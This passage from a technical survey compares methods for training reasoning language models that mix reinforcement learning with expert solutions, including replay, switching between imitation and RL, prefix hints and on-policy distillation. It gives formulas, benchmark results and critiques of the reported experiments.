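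DAVID-GRPO puts one expert trajectory into each group for the first 50 updates, reusing the same four questions. The next 215 updates use only the policy's own rollouts. The importance ratio divides by the policy's earlier probability rather than the expert's, as in Echo-GRPO's baseline. DAVID-GRPO also rewards each rollout for the share of necessary documents it finds. If no rollout earns full marks, the policy resumes the best one from its last useful search.

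Without the four examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed every question on all six benchmarks. The full method answered 22.6% of questions exactly right on average, compared with 11.9% for the best baseline with the same number of rollouts. The examples probably account for much of this lead. When Han and colleagues gave the same four examples to the competing methods, the best one reached 20.4%, close to the 22.0% that DAVID-GRPO scored on comparable training data.

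The examples also helped more within reinforcement learning than as SFT data for a first stage. But they may have taught a simple habit of continuing to search, which the policy could then refine by itself. Four solutions are unlikely to help as much with competition mathematics. The gain was also much smaller on Llama-3.2-1B (11.4% against 10.6%), and Han and colleagues note that it may shrink when developers can run more rollouts.

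### Replaying the model's own successes

The policy's earlier solutions are another source of off-policy data. They avoid the problem of the missing probability because the training code can save each token's probability when the policy writes it, then use it later to calculate the correct ratio. If the current policy has become less likely to write an old solution, the ratio reduces that solution's influence. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach and is unrelated to the rewriting method of the same name by Xia and colleagues.

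The abstract reports a gain of 18.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the GRPO baseline scored only 17.4. When Li and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for both runs, replay raised the average by 1.3 points, from 30.9 to 32.2. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was about four points with either algorithm, and training took about 15% longer.

Replay worked better when old and new solutions were in separate groups, each with its own mean. On Qwen3-1.7B, separate groups averaged 43.6, while a shared group averaged 27.2, below the 39.5 of GRPO without replay. Replaying only recent solutions also worked better than replaying all of them. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, recent solutions gave 35.8, while all solutions gave 23.8, below the 28.2 without replay.

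ExGRPO, by Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), instead puts one of the policy's earlier correct solutions in a group with seven new rollouts. It stores correct solutions to problems that the policy solves only some of the time and removes a problem once every rollout solves it. When it replays a problem, it chooses the stored solution with the lowest entropy under the current policy, because Zhan and colleagues had found that low-entropy solutions were more likely to contain valid reasoning. Without this selection, the policy could repeatedly learn from answers that were correct by luck, and in some runs it learned to write invalid code in solutions to mathematics problems.

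ExGRPO uses the correct ratio, applies LUFFY's shaping function to it, and fills half of each batch with replayed problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 48.3 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.3 for on-policy training. When replayed problems made up three quarters of the batch, it scored lower than on-policy training.

The three-point gain may be partly luck. ExGRPO is meant to favor problems of medium difficulty by weighting groups of problems with a bell curve centered on a 50% success rate. But at the chosen width of 1, a group with a 12.5% success rate still gets 93% of the weight of a group at 50%. Widening the curve to 1.5 raises this to 97%, which should hardly matter, yet the benchmark average fell to 46.2. I would therefore treat differences of about two points between single runs as uncertain.

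Replay also stabilized Llama-3.1-8B on data where on-policy training had collapsed, by reusing the few correct solutions the model found early. A weak model therefore does not always need an expert to start training. But replay provides no correct solutions for problems the model has never solved.

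## When should training imitate and when should it explore?

LUFFY scores an expert solution alongside the policy's own rollouts, so the solution's advantage determines how much the policy learns from it. Other hybrid methods keep the SFT loss for expert solutions and combine it with the reinforcement learning loss for rollouts, so they need a rule for weighting the two. HPT and SuperRL choose one loss for each prompt according to whether the rollouts succeed. ReLIFT collects the problems that the policy fails and pauses reinforcement learning to run an SFT update on them. SRFT sets its weights from the policy's entropy, and CHORD uses either a schedule or a separate weight for each token.

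### What imitation adds and what it damages

Before designing ReLIFT, Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, 2025) compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps on 8,000 problems, once with each method, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions for SFT, and tested both models on 1,000 other problems. Reinforcement learning did better on problems the original model had solved in at least three of eight attempts, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some problems it could previously solve.

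Some of this damage may be temporary. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025), the paper that introduces CHORD, tracks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 during SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Accuracy fell for the first few epochs, rose above its original level, and then slipped slightly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that the model first loses its own way of solving problems, then adapts to the expert's, and finally overfits. The model began writing long answers like the expert's before it could reason as well as the expert. After one epoch, its mathematics answers averaged 9,966 tokens, compared with 659 before training and 6,132 in the expert data.

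Gains on one subject can also come with losses on another. In an example from *TMS* (2026), 500 steps of SFT raised accuracy on MATH from 48.1% to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 66.9% to 59.1%.

Imitation seems most harmful after reinforcement learning. In *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3 on five mathematics benchmarks after SFT and 49.4 after reinforcement learning. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, the average was only 37.4. Entropy jumped and accuracy dropped as soon as SFT began. A method that alternates between the SFT and reinforcement learning losses could do this damage repeatedly.

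### One formula for both losses

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, derive both losses from one objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from the expert's demonstrations:

J = E_π[r(τ)] − μ KL(π_E ‖ π)

Here τ is a solution, r(τ) is its reward, π is the policy, π_E is the distribution of expert solutions, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

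The gradient of the first term is the standard policy gradient, E_π[r ∇log π]. The divergence in the second term equals E_E[log π_E − log π], an average over expert solutions. Training changes only log π, so the second term contributes μ E_E[∇log π], which is the SFT gradient multiplied by μ. Together:

∇J = E_π[r ∇log π] + μ E_E[∇log π]

The first average is over the policy's solutions and the second is over the expert's. To combine them, Lv and colleagues replace ∇log π with ∇π/π and average over samples from a reference distribution, π_ref, dividing by each sample's probability:

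∇J = E_ref[ (1/π_ref) × (r + μ π_E/π) × ∇π ]

The middle factor acts as a combined advantage. In practice, algorithms replace r with a relative score such as GRPO's advantage and switch off some updates for stability. This gives the *unified policy gradient estimator*:

gradient = mask × (1/π_ref) × advantage × ∇π

Its four parts are the stabilization mask, the reference policy denominator, the advantage estimate and the likelihood gradient. The mask removes updates that could destabilize training, as clipping does. The denominator determines how much extra weight unlikely tokens receive. The likelihood gradient, ∇π, gives the change in the parameters that makes a solution more probable. It is the same for every method, but the other three parts differ:

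| Update | Mask | Denominator | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on expert solutions | None | Probability under the current policy | 1 |
| GRPO on rollouts | Clipping | Probability under the policy that wrote the rollout | Reward relative to the group |
| LUFFY on expert solutions | None | 1 | Reward relative to the mixed group |

LUFFY also multiplies its update by the slope of its shaping function. For an expert token with probability 0.01, SFT multiplies ∇π by 1/0.01 = 100. If all seven of the policy's rollouts fail, LUFFY multiplies ∇π by 0.875 without shaping and by about 7.2 with shaping.

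The formula is useful for comparisons like this, but it doesn't show that one loss can combine the two "without intrinsic conflict", as Lv and colleagues conclude. The gradient of a sum is always the sum of the gradients, even when those gradients point in opposite directions.

Suppose that for one prompt the policy writes its own correct solution 70% of the time, the expert's correct solution 10% of the time and a wrong solution 20% of the time. If each solution has its own logit, the policy gradient for the logit of the policy's own correct solution is +0.14, while the gradient from SFT on the expert's solution is −0.70. SFT therefore takes probability from the policy's own correct solution, and some of it goes to the wrong one. An SFT step of size 0.1 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to about 79.5%.

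The derivation also doesn't determine how large μ should be or when it should change, and it doesn't justify LUFFY's denominator of 1, which Lv and colleagues acknowledge introduces bias. The change to a reference distribution requires samples that cover every solution the policy might write, which a small set of demonstrations can't provide.

When every rollout for a prompt fails, GRPO produces no gradient for that prompt, so there is no GRPO gradient for SFT to conflict with. This is a good reason to use SFT on failed prompts, although the SFT update can still affect other prompts through the shared parameters.

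### Switching prompt by prompt

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), the method that Lv and colleagues propose, applies this idea directly. The policy writes eight rollouts for each prompt, and the training code calculates the share that are correct. If the share is at or below a threshold, γ, the prompt contributes only an SFT loss on the expert solution. Otherwise, it contributes only a reinforcement learning loss on the rollouts. They set γ to 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama-3.1-8B:

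| Correct rollouts | Qwen, γ = 0 | Llama, γ = 2/8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | SFT | SFT |
| 1 or 2 of 8 | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
| 3 to 7 of 8 | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| 8 of 8 | Reinforcement learning, but no gradient | Reinforcement learning, but no gradient |

(One passage in the paper implies that a prompt exactly at the threshold gets reinforcement learning. The formula, which appears twice, assigns it to SFT.)

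The threshold matters most for problems the policy has partly learned. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, training will use SFT on about 6% of visits with a threshold of 0 and on 55% with a threshold of 2/8.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, HPT averaged 41.9 on six mathematics benchmarks with a threshold of 0, 38.7 with 1/8 and 39.0 with 2/8. The higher thresholds, which lead to more imitation, did not help this model. Lv and colleagues report no such comparison for Llama, so it is unclear whether 2/8 is the better choice there.

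They also replaced the SFT loss with LUFFY's off-policy loss while continuing to use reinforcement learning on the other prompts. The average score fell from 41.9 to 38.1. Combining the SFT and LUFFY losses, with weights chosen by a search, gave 40.3. SFT's advantage makes sense on prompts the policy has just failed, because the expert's solution probably contains very unlikely tokens, and LUFFY's updates on such tokens are much smaller than SFT's. But these are single runs on a small model, and the 1.6-point gap between SFT and the combined loss could be chance.

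HPT relied heavily on SFT at first, then used it less as the policy improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took longer to make this shift than the 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, HPT averaged 52.7, compared with 43.1 for GRPO and 49.8 for LUFFY. It also had the highest pass@1024 overall on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, so the higher accuracy did not reduce coverage.

On MATH-500, HPT solved 43 problems that LUFFY missed, and LUFFY solved 16 that HPT missed, giving HPT a net lead of 27. But the accuracy scores in the same paper, 89.2% for HPT and 88.4% for LUFFY, imply a lead of only four problems. The two comparisons may use different samples. Given this discrepancy, the counts are weak evidence that HPT learned many problems LUFFY couldn't.

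*SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule as HPT with a threshold of 0, but with five rollouts per prompt. Across five training sets and seven test sets, it beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of 35 combinations, lost in 10 and tied in 1. It used SFT 728 times when training on OpenR1's difficult problems but only 19 times on GSM8K.

When trained on HiTab, a set of questions about tables, SuperRL scored 18.5% on the HiTab test, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single success ended imitation of a problem before the policy had learned to reason about tables. Requiring more successes might help on such tasks, although a higher threshold lowered HPT's scores in mathematics.

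Learning the weights of the two losses during training can greatly reduce accuracy. When trained on OpenR1, a version of SuperRL that learned these weights scored 10.4% on GSM8K, compared with 73.7% for SuperRL's simple switch and 57.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

### Saving hard problems for separate updates

ReLIFT also uses SFT on problems where all eight rollouts fail. The training code adds each failed problem and its expert solution to a buffer. When the buffer contains 64 problems, the code makes one SFT update and then resumes reinforcement learning. The SFT loss includes a small entropy bonus so that imitation doesn't make the policy too certain.

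On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT averaged 52.6 on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.9 for reinforcement learning and 49.0 for SFT. It used 8,640 expert solutions instead of about 46,000.

Both the timing and the choice of problems mattered. When Ma and colleagues ran SFT updates at fixed intervals, the average was 49.1. When they kept ReLIFT's timing but filled the buffer with random problems outside the hardest group, it was 45.5. Imitation therefore seems less useful, or more harmful, on problems the policy can already sometimes solve.

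The worst version followed every reinforcement learning update with an SFT update on the same batch. It averaged 23.8, below the untrained model's 31.4. Each loss alone had improved the model, so this is strong evidence that the two can interfere with each other.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the objectives conflicted. The length of the answers points to another possible cause. The answers averaged 6,743 tokens, compared with 5,533 after SFT alone, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The policy may have been stuck in the early phase seen in the CHORD experiment, where a model copies the expert's length but not its accuracy. SFT alone used a learning rate 50 times higher, which could have taken the model through this phase faster.

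Ma and colleagues also varied the size of the buffer and the number of correct rollouts that a problem could have and still enter it. These are the average scores on the five mathematics benchmarks after 400 steps:

| Problems in the buffer | Buffer of 32 | Buffer of 64 | Buffer of 128 | Buffer of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 correct | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| At most 1 of 8 correct | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
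| At most 2 of 8 correct | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

A looser rule worked about as well as the strict one with a larger buffer. A larger buffer puts more solutions into each SFT update but makes the updates less frequent. With the strict rule, halving the buffer from 64 to 32 lowered the score by 7.9 points, although it should hardly have changed how many solutions the policy saw. The frequency of SFT updates therefore seems to matter more than the exact threshold. The same effect could explain some of HPT's losses at higher thresholds, where more prompts used SFT.

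### Weights from entropy

SRFT uses both losses throughout training. Like LUFFY, it puts expert solutions in the same group as the policy's rollouts, but it also trains on them with SFT. Two weights depend on the policy's entropy, H:

SFT weight = 0.5 × exp(−H)

weight of correct rollouts = 0.1 × exp(H)

At an entropy of 1, these weights are about 0.18 and 0.27. At an entropy of 0, they are 0.5 and 0.1. Wrong rollouts always have a weight of 1.

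Fu and colleagues lower the SFT weight when entropy is high, because unfamiliar solutions could disrupt a policy that is still uncertain. When entropy is low, they lower the weight of correct rollouts so that the policy doesn't keep concentrating on the solutions it already produces most often. The SFT weight therefore rises as entropy falls, whereas HPT usually imitates less as training progresses.

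SRFT averaged 59.1 on five mathematics benchmarks. Fixing its SFT weight at 1 lowered the average to 55.1, and fixing its rollout weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2. The SFT weight normally never exceeds 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubled the amount of imitation as well as making it constant. A constant weight of 0.2 or 0.3 might have worked just as well as the varying one. SRFT's official code was not public, so Lv and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which averaged 44.2 on six benchmarks, close to GRPO's 43.1.

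### A schedule, or a weight for each token

CHORD combines the losses as

L = (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_SFT

The first version, CHORD-μ, lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps, then holds it there. SFT-then-RL is the extreme case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 at once. Every constant value of μ that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse than the schedule, and some did worse than reinforcement learning alone. A constant value of 0.02 did little damage but brought no significant improvement.

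The second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability under the policy. This weight is highest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero for tokens that are nearly certain or very unlikely.

If CHORD-φ's weight acts as a constant multiplier, it changes SFT's factor from 1 − p to p(1 − p)². At p = 0.01, this factor is about 0.010, compared with 0.082 for LUFFY with shaping. At p = 0.9, both are about 0.009. LUFFY therefore gives unlikely tokens a much larger factor than CHORD-φ does, while both methods give a small factor to tokens that are already likely under the policy.

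Zhang and colleagues found that plain SFT alongside reinforcement learning made entropy rise sharply, while weighting each token by its probability p made entropy collapse, as in LUFFY without shaping. Weighting by p(1 − p) avoided the collapse. The two weights are nearly equal for very unlikely tokens, so the likely tokens probably caused the collapse.

They tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

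| Training | Average on AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Average length of mathematics answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 24.6 | 45.8 | 1,423 tokens |
| CHORD-μ | 32.3 | 43.3 | 6,081 tokens |
| CHORD-φ | 32.6 | 56.2 | 2,444 tokens |

The two versions did equally well on competition mathematics, but CHORD-μ adopted the expert's long answers and CHORD-φ mostly did not. This suggests that a policy can learn from an expert without fully copying its style.

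CHORD-φ's lead on MMLU-Pro is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained model at 24.7%, while Ma and colleagues measured it at 53.1%. The CHORD evaluation may have marked many answers wrong because of their format. If so, part of the apparent gain in general reasoning would come from better formatting.

With a Llama policy, the methods that imitate most gained more when the expert's style was closer to the policy's. This fits the idea that unfamiliar solutions cause much of the disruption.

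### Expert solutions treated as the policy's own

Before settling on SuperRL's switch, Liu and colleagues tried adding expert solutions to GRPO as if the current policy had written them. Validation accuracy declined throughout training, and the policy moved further from its reference model than it did under plain GRPO. They conclude that expert solutions from a fixed dataset make GRPO less stable. They report neither scores nor model size for these runs, so the severity of the problem is hard to judge.

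This result may differ from LUFFY's success because the two methods give expert tokens very different weights. If the training code treats an expert solution as the policy's own, every importance ratio starts at 1, and the first update is an SFT update multiplied by the advantage. For a token with a probability of 0.01, that update is about twelve times as large as LUFFY's at the same advantage.

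In Liu and colleagues' formula, the expert term is an SFT loss multiplied by the reward and a constant. A correct expert solution always has a reward of 1, so the policy imitates it with constant weight on every prompt, including those it can already solve. The failure is therefore consistent with CHORD's poor results at constant μ and with ReLIFT's collapse when SFT followed every update.

Results from other teams support this explanation. Expert solutions also lowered accuracy in Echo-GRPO's baseline, where the ratios started at 1. DAVID-GRPO used the same kind of ratio successfully, but with very few expert examples and only early in training. SRFT reported gains with expert solutions in the group, but did not test removing them while keeping the SFT loss.

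Other differences may have contributed. SuperRL's standard setup limited the prompt and answer to 2,048 tokens in total and included a small KL penalty. LUFFY allowed expert solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and had no such penalty.

Liu and colleagues also had the policy rewrite the expert solutions in its own words, which again brought no improvement, although similar rewriting had helped Echo-GRPO on video questions. In the SuperRL experiment, each rewritten solution kept the expert's reward even if the policy had introduced a mistake, so training could reinforce wrong reasoning. Critique-GRPO checks its revisions, and doing the same here would at least have caught the rewritten solutions that reached a wrong answer.

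## Can expert solutions guide a model without being imitated?

Most of the hybrid methods so far train the policy to reproduce expert text. Prefix methods instead give the policy the opening of a correct solution, the *prefix*, and have it write the rest. A verifier checks the final answer, and in the simplest versions the policy trains only on the part it wrote. The prefix then acts as part of the prompt, so training doesn't require the expert's probability of writing it. RGPO also revealed parts of a solution, but it then trained the policy to reproduce the guided solution from the problem alone.

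### A problem that needs one idea

Setlur and colleagues introduce a method called PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs*. One of the paper's hard problems describes a group of 300 people in which everyone has fewer than k friends. For small values of k, new friendships can always bring everyone up to exactly k. The task is to find the smallest k for which this can fail. The problem is easier to approach as a graph, with a point for each person and a line for each friendship.

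As an invented example, suppose the policy thinks of the key idea in one attempt in 1,000, solves the problem half the time when it does, and never solves it otherwise. Its success rate is 0.05%, so a group of eight rollouts contains a correct solution on only about one in 250 visits to the problem. If the prefix ends just after the key idea, the success rate is 50%, and 99% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers, so GRPO can learn from almost every visit.

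Real models can behave much like this. Setlur and colleagues measured accuracy on five problems with prefixes of different lengths. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, then jumped.

But an update that excludes the prefix doesn't directly make the idea more likely. If training raised the success rate after the idea from 50% to 90% and changed nothing else, the policy would solve the original problem 0.09% of the time instead of 0.05%. Prefix training is therefore useful only if training on the endings also changes how the policy begins its solutions.

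### How PrefixRL works

Setlur and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long reasoning, then selected 1,000 competition problems on which the trained model failed all 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the same model until it produced one correct solution to each problem. The "expert" in the main experiments was therefore the model itself, with a verifier and many attempts.

They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This gave 3,000 prefixed problems, which they mixed with the 1,000 original ones. The policy generated eight rollouts per problem, and they masked the gradient on the prefix tokens, so those tokens contributed nothing to the update.

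The training objective is the sum of two expected rewards:

J_prefix(π) = Σ (expected reward on each prefixed problem) + Σ (expected reward on each original problem)

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the second part alone, which is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The proof assumes that every stored solution is correct and that the model can represent a policy that writes exactly those solutions with probability 1. Such a policy earns full reward on every original problem, and also on every prefixed problem because it continues each prefix correctly. No policy can earn more, so any policy that maximizes the sum must also earn full reward on both kinds of problem.

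The second assumption is essential. Suppose a model could represent only two policies. The first always solves the three prefixed versions of a problem but never the original, for a total of 3.0. The second solves each of the four versions 60% of the time, for a total of 2.4. Maximizing the objective would select the first policy, which is useless on the original problem. The assumption rules this out by guaranteeing that the model can represent a policy that always solves all four versions, for a total of 4.0.

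A large model can probably memorize 1,000 solutions, so the assumption is plausible. But real training may never reach the maximum, and the theorem covers only the training problems. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer PrefixRL to SFT, because under the same assumption, a policy that perfectly imitated the stored solutions would solve every training problem too.

In theory, prefixes can also speed up learning. In the extreme case, the policy must guess a hidden string of zeros and ones and earns a reward only if the whole string is right. A string of 20 digits has about a million possibilities. With prefixes, the policy can learn the digits one at a time from last to first, which takes at most two tries per digit, or 40 in all. However, the formal result covers an algorithm with a learned value estimate, which the experiments didn't use, and most mathematics problems, unlike this example,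 have more than one correct solution.

### What PrefixRL gained

The strongest baseline was SFT on the same stored solutions followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. At equal computation, its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times the baseline's, a lead of over 45 points. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 30 points. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, PrefixRL with Llama led the same baseline by 12 points.

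The AIME result is better evidence of general improvement than the result on the training problems, which the policy had practiced many times. PrefixRL's advantage over the baselines on AIME grew with the number of attempts, reaching 28 points at pass@64, so the method evidently didn't raise accuracy by narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

However, the SFT stage used only 1,000 solutions. It concentrated the model's next-token probabilities so much that entropy fell as low as 0.01 during the reinforcement learning that followed, and pass@64 began to drop after about 100 updates. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that more SFT data would partly fix this. Their result is therefore good evidence that prefixes make better use of a small set of solutions to very hard problems, but it doesn't show how PrefixRL would compare with SFT on the roughly 45,000 expert solutions that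 LUFFY used.

### How practice on endings changes beginnings

To test whether the improvement transfers, Setlur and colleagues trained some models on prefixed problems alone. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and finally on the original problems. They call this *back-generalization*. It was slower when training used only very long prefixes, but some improvement appeared after 800 updates.

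The policy learned more than how to reproduce the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the policy used it in nearly 90% of its completions. During training this share fell steadily, while the share using Dirichlet's theorem rose from under 2%. The same shift appeared on the original problem. SFT on the stored solution would have reinforced the Erdős–Gallai theorem whether or not it was a good choice. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from keyword counts on a single problem.

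In another experiment, the policy trained on a question about scheduling games among 30 sports teams, with a solution to the friendship problem placed before it in the prompt. Both problems are about how many connections each member of a group can have. Pass@4 rose to 63% on the scheduling problem and to 60% on the friendship problem, which appeared only in the prompt. When the policy trained on the scheduling problem alone, pass@4 on that problem rose to 18%. An unrelated geometry problem in the prompt did not produce this benefit.

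Memorization doesn't explain this, because the solution in the prompt hardly became more likely under the policy. Setlur and colleagues suggest that backtracking does. A model that writes long reasoning often abandons an approach and starts again, so while completing a prefix it may pass through internal states similar to those at the start of the problem. Rewards earned from those states would change how it begins the problem. This is speculation, but it would explain why the transfer was strong only between related problems.

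Transfer also depended on which model's solutions the prefixes came from. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B helped Llama about as much as Llama's own, but transfer was weaker when training used mostly long prefixes. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, and Llama needed more attempts to produce correct solutions.

### A hint only after failure

PrefixRL chooses its prefixes before training and keeps them fixed. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts them to the policy's current ability. If at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, training continues as in GRPO. If all eight fail, the code divides an expert solution into ten parts and gives the policy the first half as a hint. It lengthens the hint if every new attempt fails and shortens it if every attempt succeeds, until some succeed and some fail. The policy then trains only on its own completions.

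The motivation is that a small model may be able to continue from a point an expert has reached, even if it can't imitate an expert that skips steps. In one of the paper's tests, SFT on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GPQA from 25.8% to 12.1%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the answers were probably unfinished or unreadable.

BREAD had its largest lead over SFT followed by GRPO with Qwen2.5-3B on NuminaMath-CoT, a large set of mathematics problems. It reached 64.7%, compared with 53.7% for SFT followed by GRPO and 47.5% for GRPO alone, and used expert solutions for only 36.7% of the problems. On MATH with the same model, and on both datasets with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BREAD finished within 1.5 points of the best version of SFT followed by GRPO.

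The advantage may be larger on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues collected 500 problems that the 3-billion-parameter model had failed three times even after SFT, and trained on 80% of them. On the remaining 20%, BREAD improved clearly while the other methods improved little or not at all. They also found that training with 40% of each solution as a hint raised accuracy on questions without hints, which is evidence that back-generalization occurs in a smaller model.

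### Training on the prefix as well

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, which starts one rollout in each group from an expert prefix and also trains the policy on that prefix. The prefix and its completion get the same advantage, so if the guided rollout succeeds and all the ordinary ones fail, the prefix receives a large positive advantage.

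Expert tokens can be very unlikely under the policy, in which case their updates could overwhelm the rest. Prefix-RFT therefore trains only on the prefix tokens where the policy's entropy is highest, meaning its probability is spread most evenly over possible next tokens. The prefixes start long and become shorter on average, so training moves gradually from imitation to exploration.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 on six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY averaged 50.1, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 48.2.

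This design can penalize a good prefix for a bad completion. Suppose three of seven ordinary rollouts are correct and the guided one fails. The group's mean reward is 0.375, so without division by the standard deviation, the expert's correct prefix gets an advantage of −0.375 and becomes less likely.

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a *rollback*, which replaces a failed guided completion with the full expert solution. In the same example, the group would then have four correct solutions out of eight, and the expert's solution would get +0.5. MOER trains on both the prefix and the completion with a form of SFT that limits the influence of very unlikely tokens.

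In MOER, the expert's prefix shrinks from 100% to 10% of the solution during training, but rollbacks to the full expert solution keep the expert's average share higher. If the prefix is 10% of the solution and 40% of completions fail, the average share is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100% = 46%. The policy therefore still imitates the expert a good deal on problems it can't finish.

MOER averaged 49.1 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.4 for LUFFY in Zhong and colleagues' own run. Without rollback, training collapsed and the best saved model scored 46.2. A version that used MOER's losses but always inserted the full expert solution scored 48.6, so the shrinking prefix added only half a point. MOER's advantage over LUFFY was larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where MOER scored 38.3% and LUFFY scored 33.8%.

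Zhong and colleagues also argue that completions after an expert prefix are effectively off-policy, because the policy would rarely reach that point on its own. The completion tokens are still exactly on-policy given the prefix, so the importance ratio needs no correction. The prefix does change which situations the policy practices in, and MOER adds a bias by keeping only successful completions. Treating the completions as on-policy made answers grow too long late in training but lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

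Prefix-RFT averaged 44.3 when Zhong and colleagues ran it, 7.5 points below the score Huang and colleagues reported with the same base model and training data. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low score to failed completions, but this can't explain why the original run did so much better. Differences in implementation seem a more likely explanation. The two papers also report identical scores on every benchmark for SFT, for reinforcement learning, and for the two in sequence. These scores therefore appear to come from a shared source, and a mistake in that source would affect the comparisons in both papers.

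### Help with single tokens

Guidance can also enter while the policy is writing. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce MENTOR, which runs an expert model alongside the policy and mixes their next-token probabilities:

p_mixed = (1 − w) p_policy + w p_expert, with w = min(1, H/γ)

Here H is the policy's entropy at that position and γ is a threshold set from the entropies in the batch. Suppose the policy gives a useful token a probability of 0.01 and the expert gives it 0.60. If the policy's entropy is at the threshold, the token's probability rises to the expert's 0.60. At half the threshold, it rises to 0.305. At a twentieth, it rises to only about 0.04, so the expert does little to correct a policy that is confidently wrong.

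Some rollouts in each group use this mixture, and the rest come from the policy alone. A guided solution gets a positive advantage if it scores above the unguided average, and zero otherwise. The policy therefore learns the expert's choices only from solutions that did well. The weight of these solutions declines during training.

Across nine benchmarks, MENTOR outscored on-policy reinforcement learning by 3.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 4.3 with Qwen2.5-3B and 3.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. LUFFY gained less than one point on each model. QuestA, which gives the first half of an expert solution as a hint, gained 1.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B but lost 1.6 on Llama. Jiang and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't finish the solution once the hint ends.

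MENTOR's policy also adopted the expert's use of "verify" but not its frequent use of "okay" and "wait", which LUFFY copied. However, a file of solutions isn't enough for MENTOR, which requires an expert that shares the policy's vocabulary and runs throughout training.

The five methods therefore differ in how much of the expert's text they reinforce:

| Method | When guidance enters | What the policy receives | Expert tokens that training reinforces |
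| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrefixRL | In three quarters of the training prompts | 40% to 80% of a correct solution, usually its own | None |
| BREAD | After every unguided rollout fails | A hint whose length depends on the policy's success | None |
| Prefix-RFT | In one rollout per group | An opening that gets shorter on average | The most uncertain ones, if the solution scores above average |
| MOER | In the guided rollouts of each group | An opening that shrinks from 100% to 10% | All in the prefix, or the full solution after a failure |
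| MENTOR | At uncertain positions in some rollouts | The expert's next-token probabilities | Those in solutions that score above the unguided average |

### On-policy distillation

A teacher can also guide the policy after the policy has finished writing. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model writes each solution entirely by itself and the teacher scores every token.

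In the version in *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026), each token's advantage is

A = log p_teacher − log p_student

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.1. The student therefore gets a separate signal for each token, even when all eight rollouts fail. But if the teacher gave the first of these tokens a probability of one in a million, the advantage would be about −13, and according to the paper, values this extreme can destabilize training.

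This formula rewards only tokens the student generates, so a missing idea gets no direct reward until the student tries it. The loss in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it can make the idea more likely as soon as the student reaches a point where the teacher gives it a high probability. The student then imitates the teacher's probabilities, although it never copies a solution.

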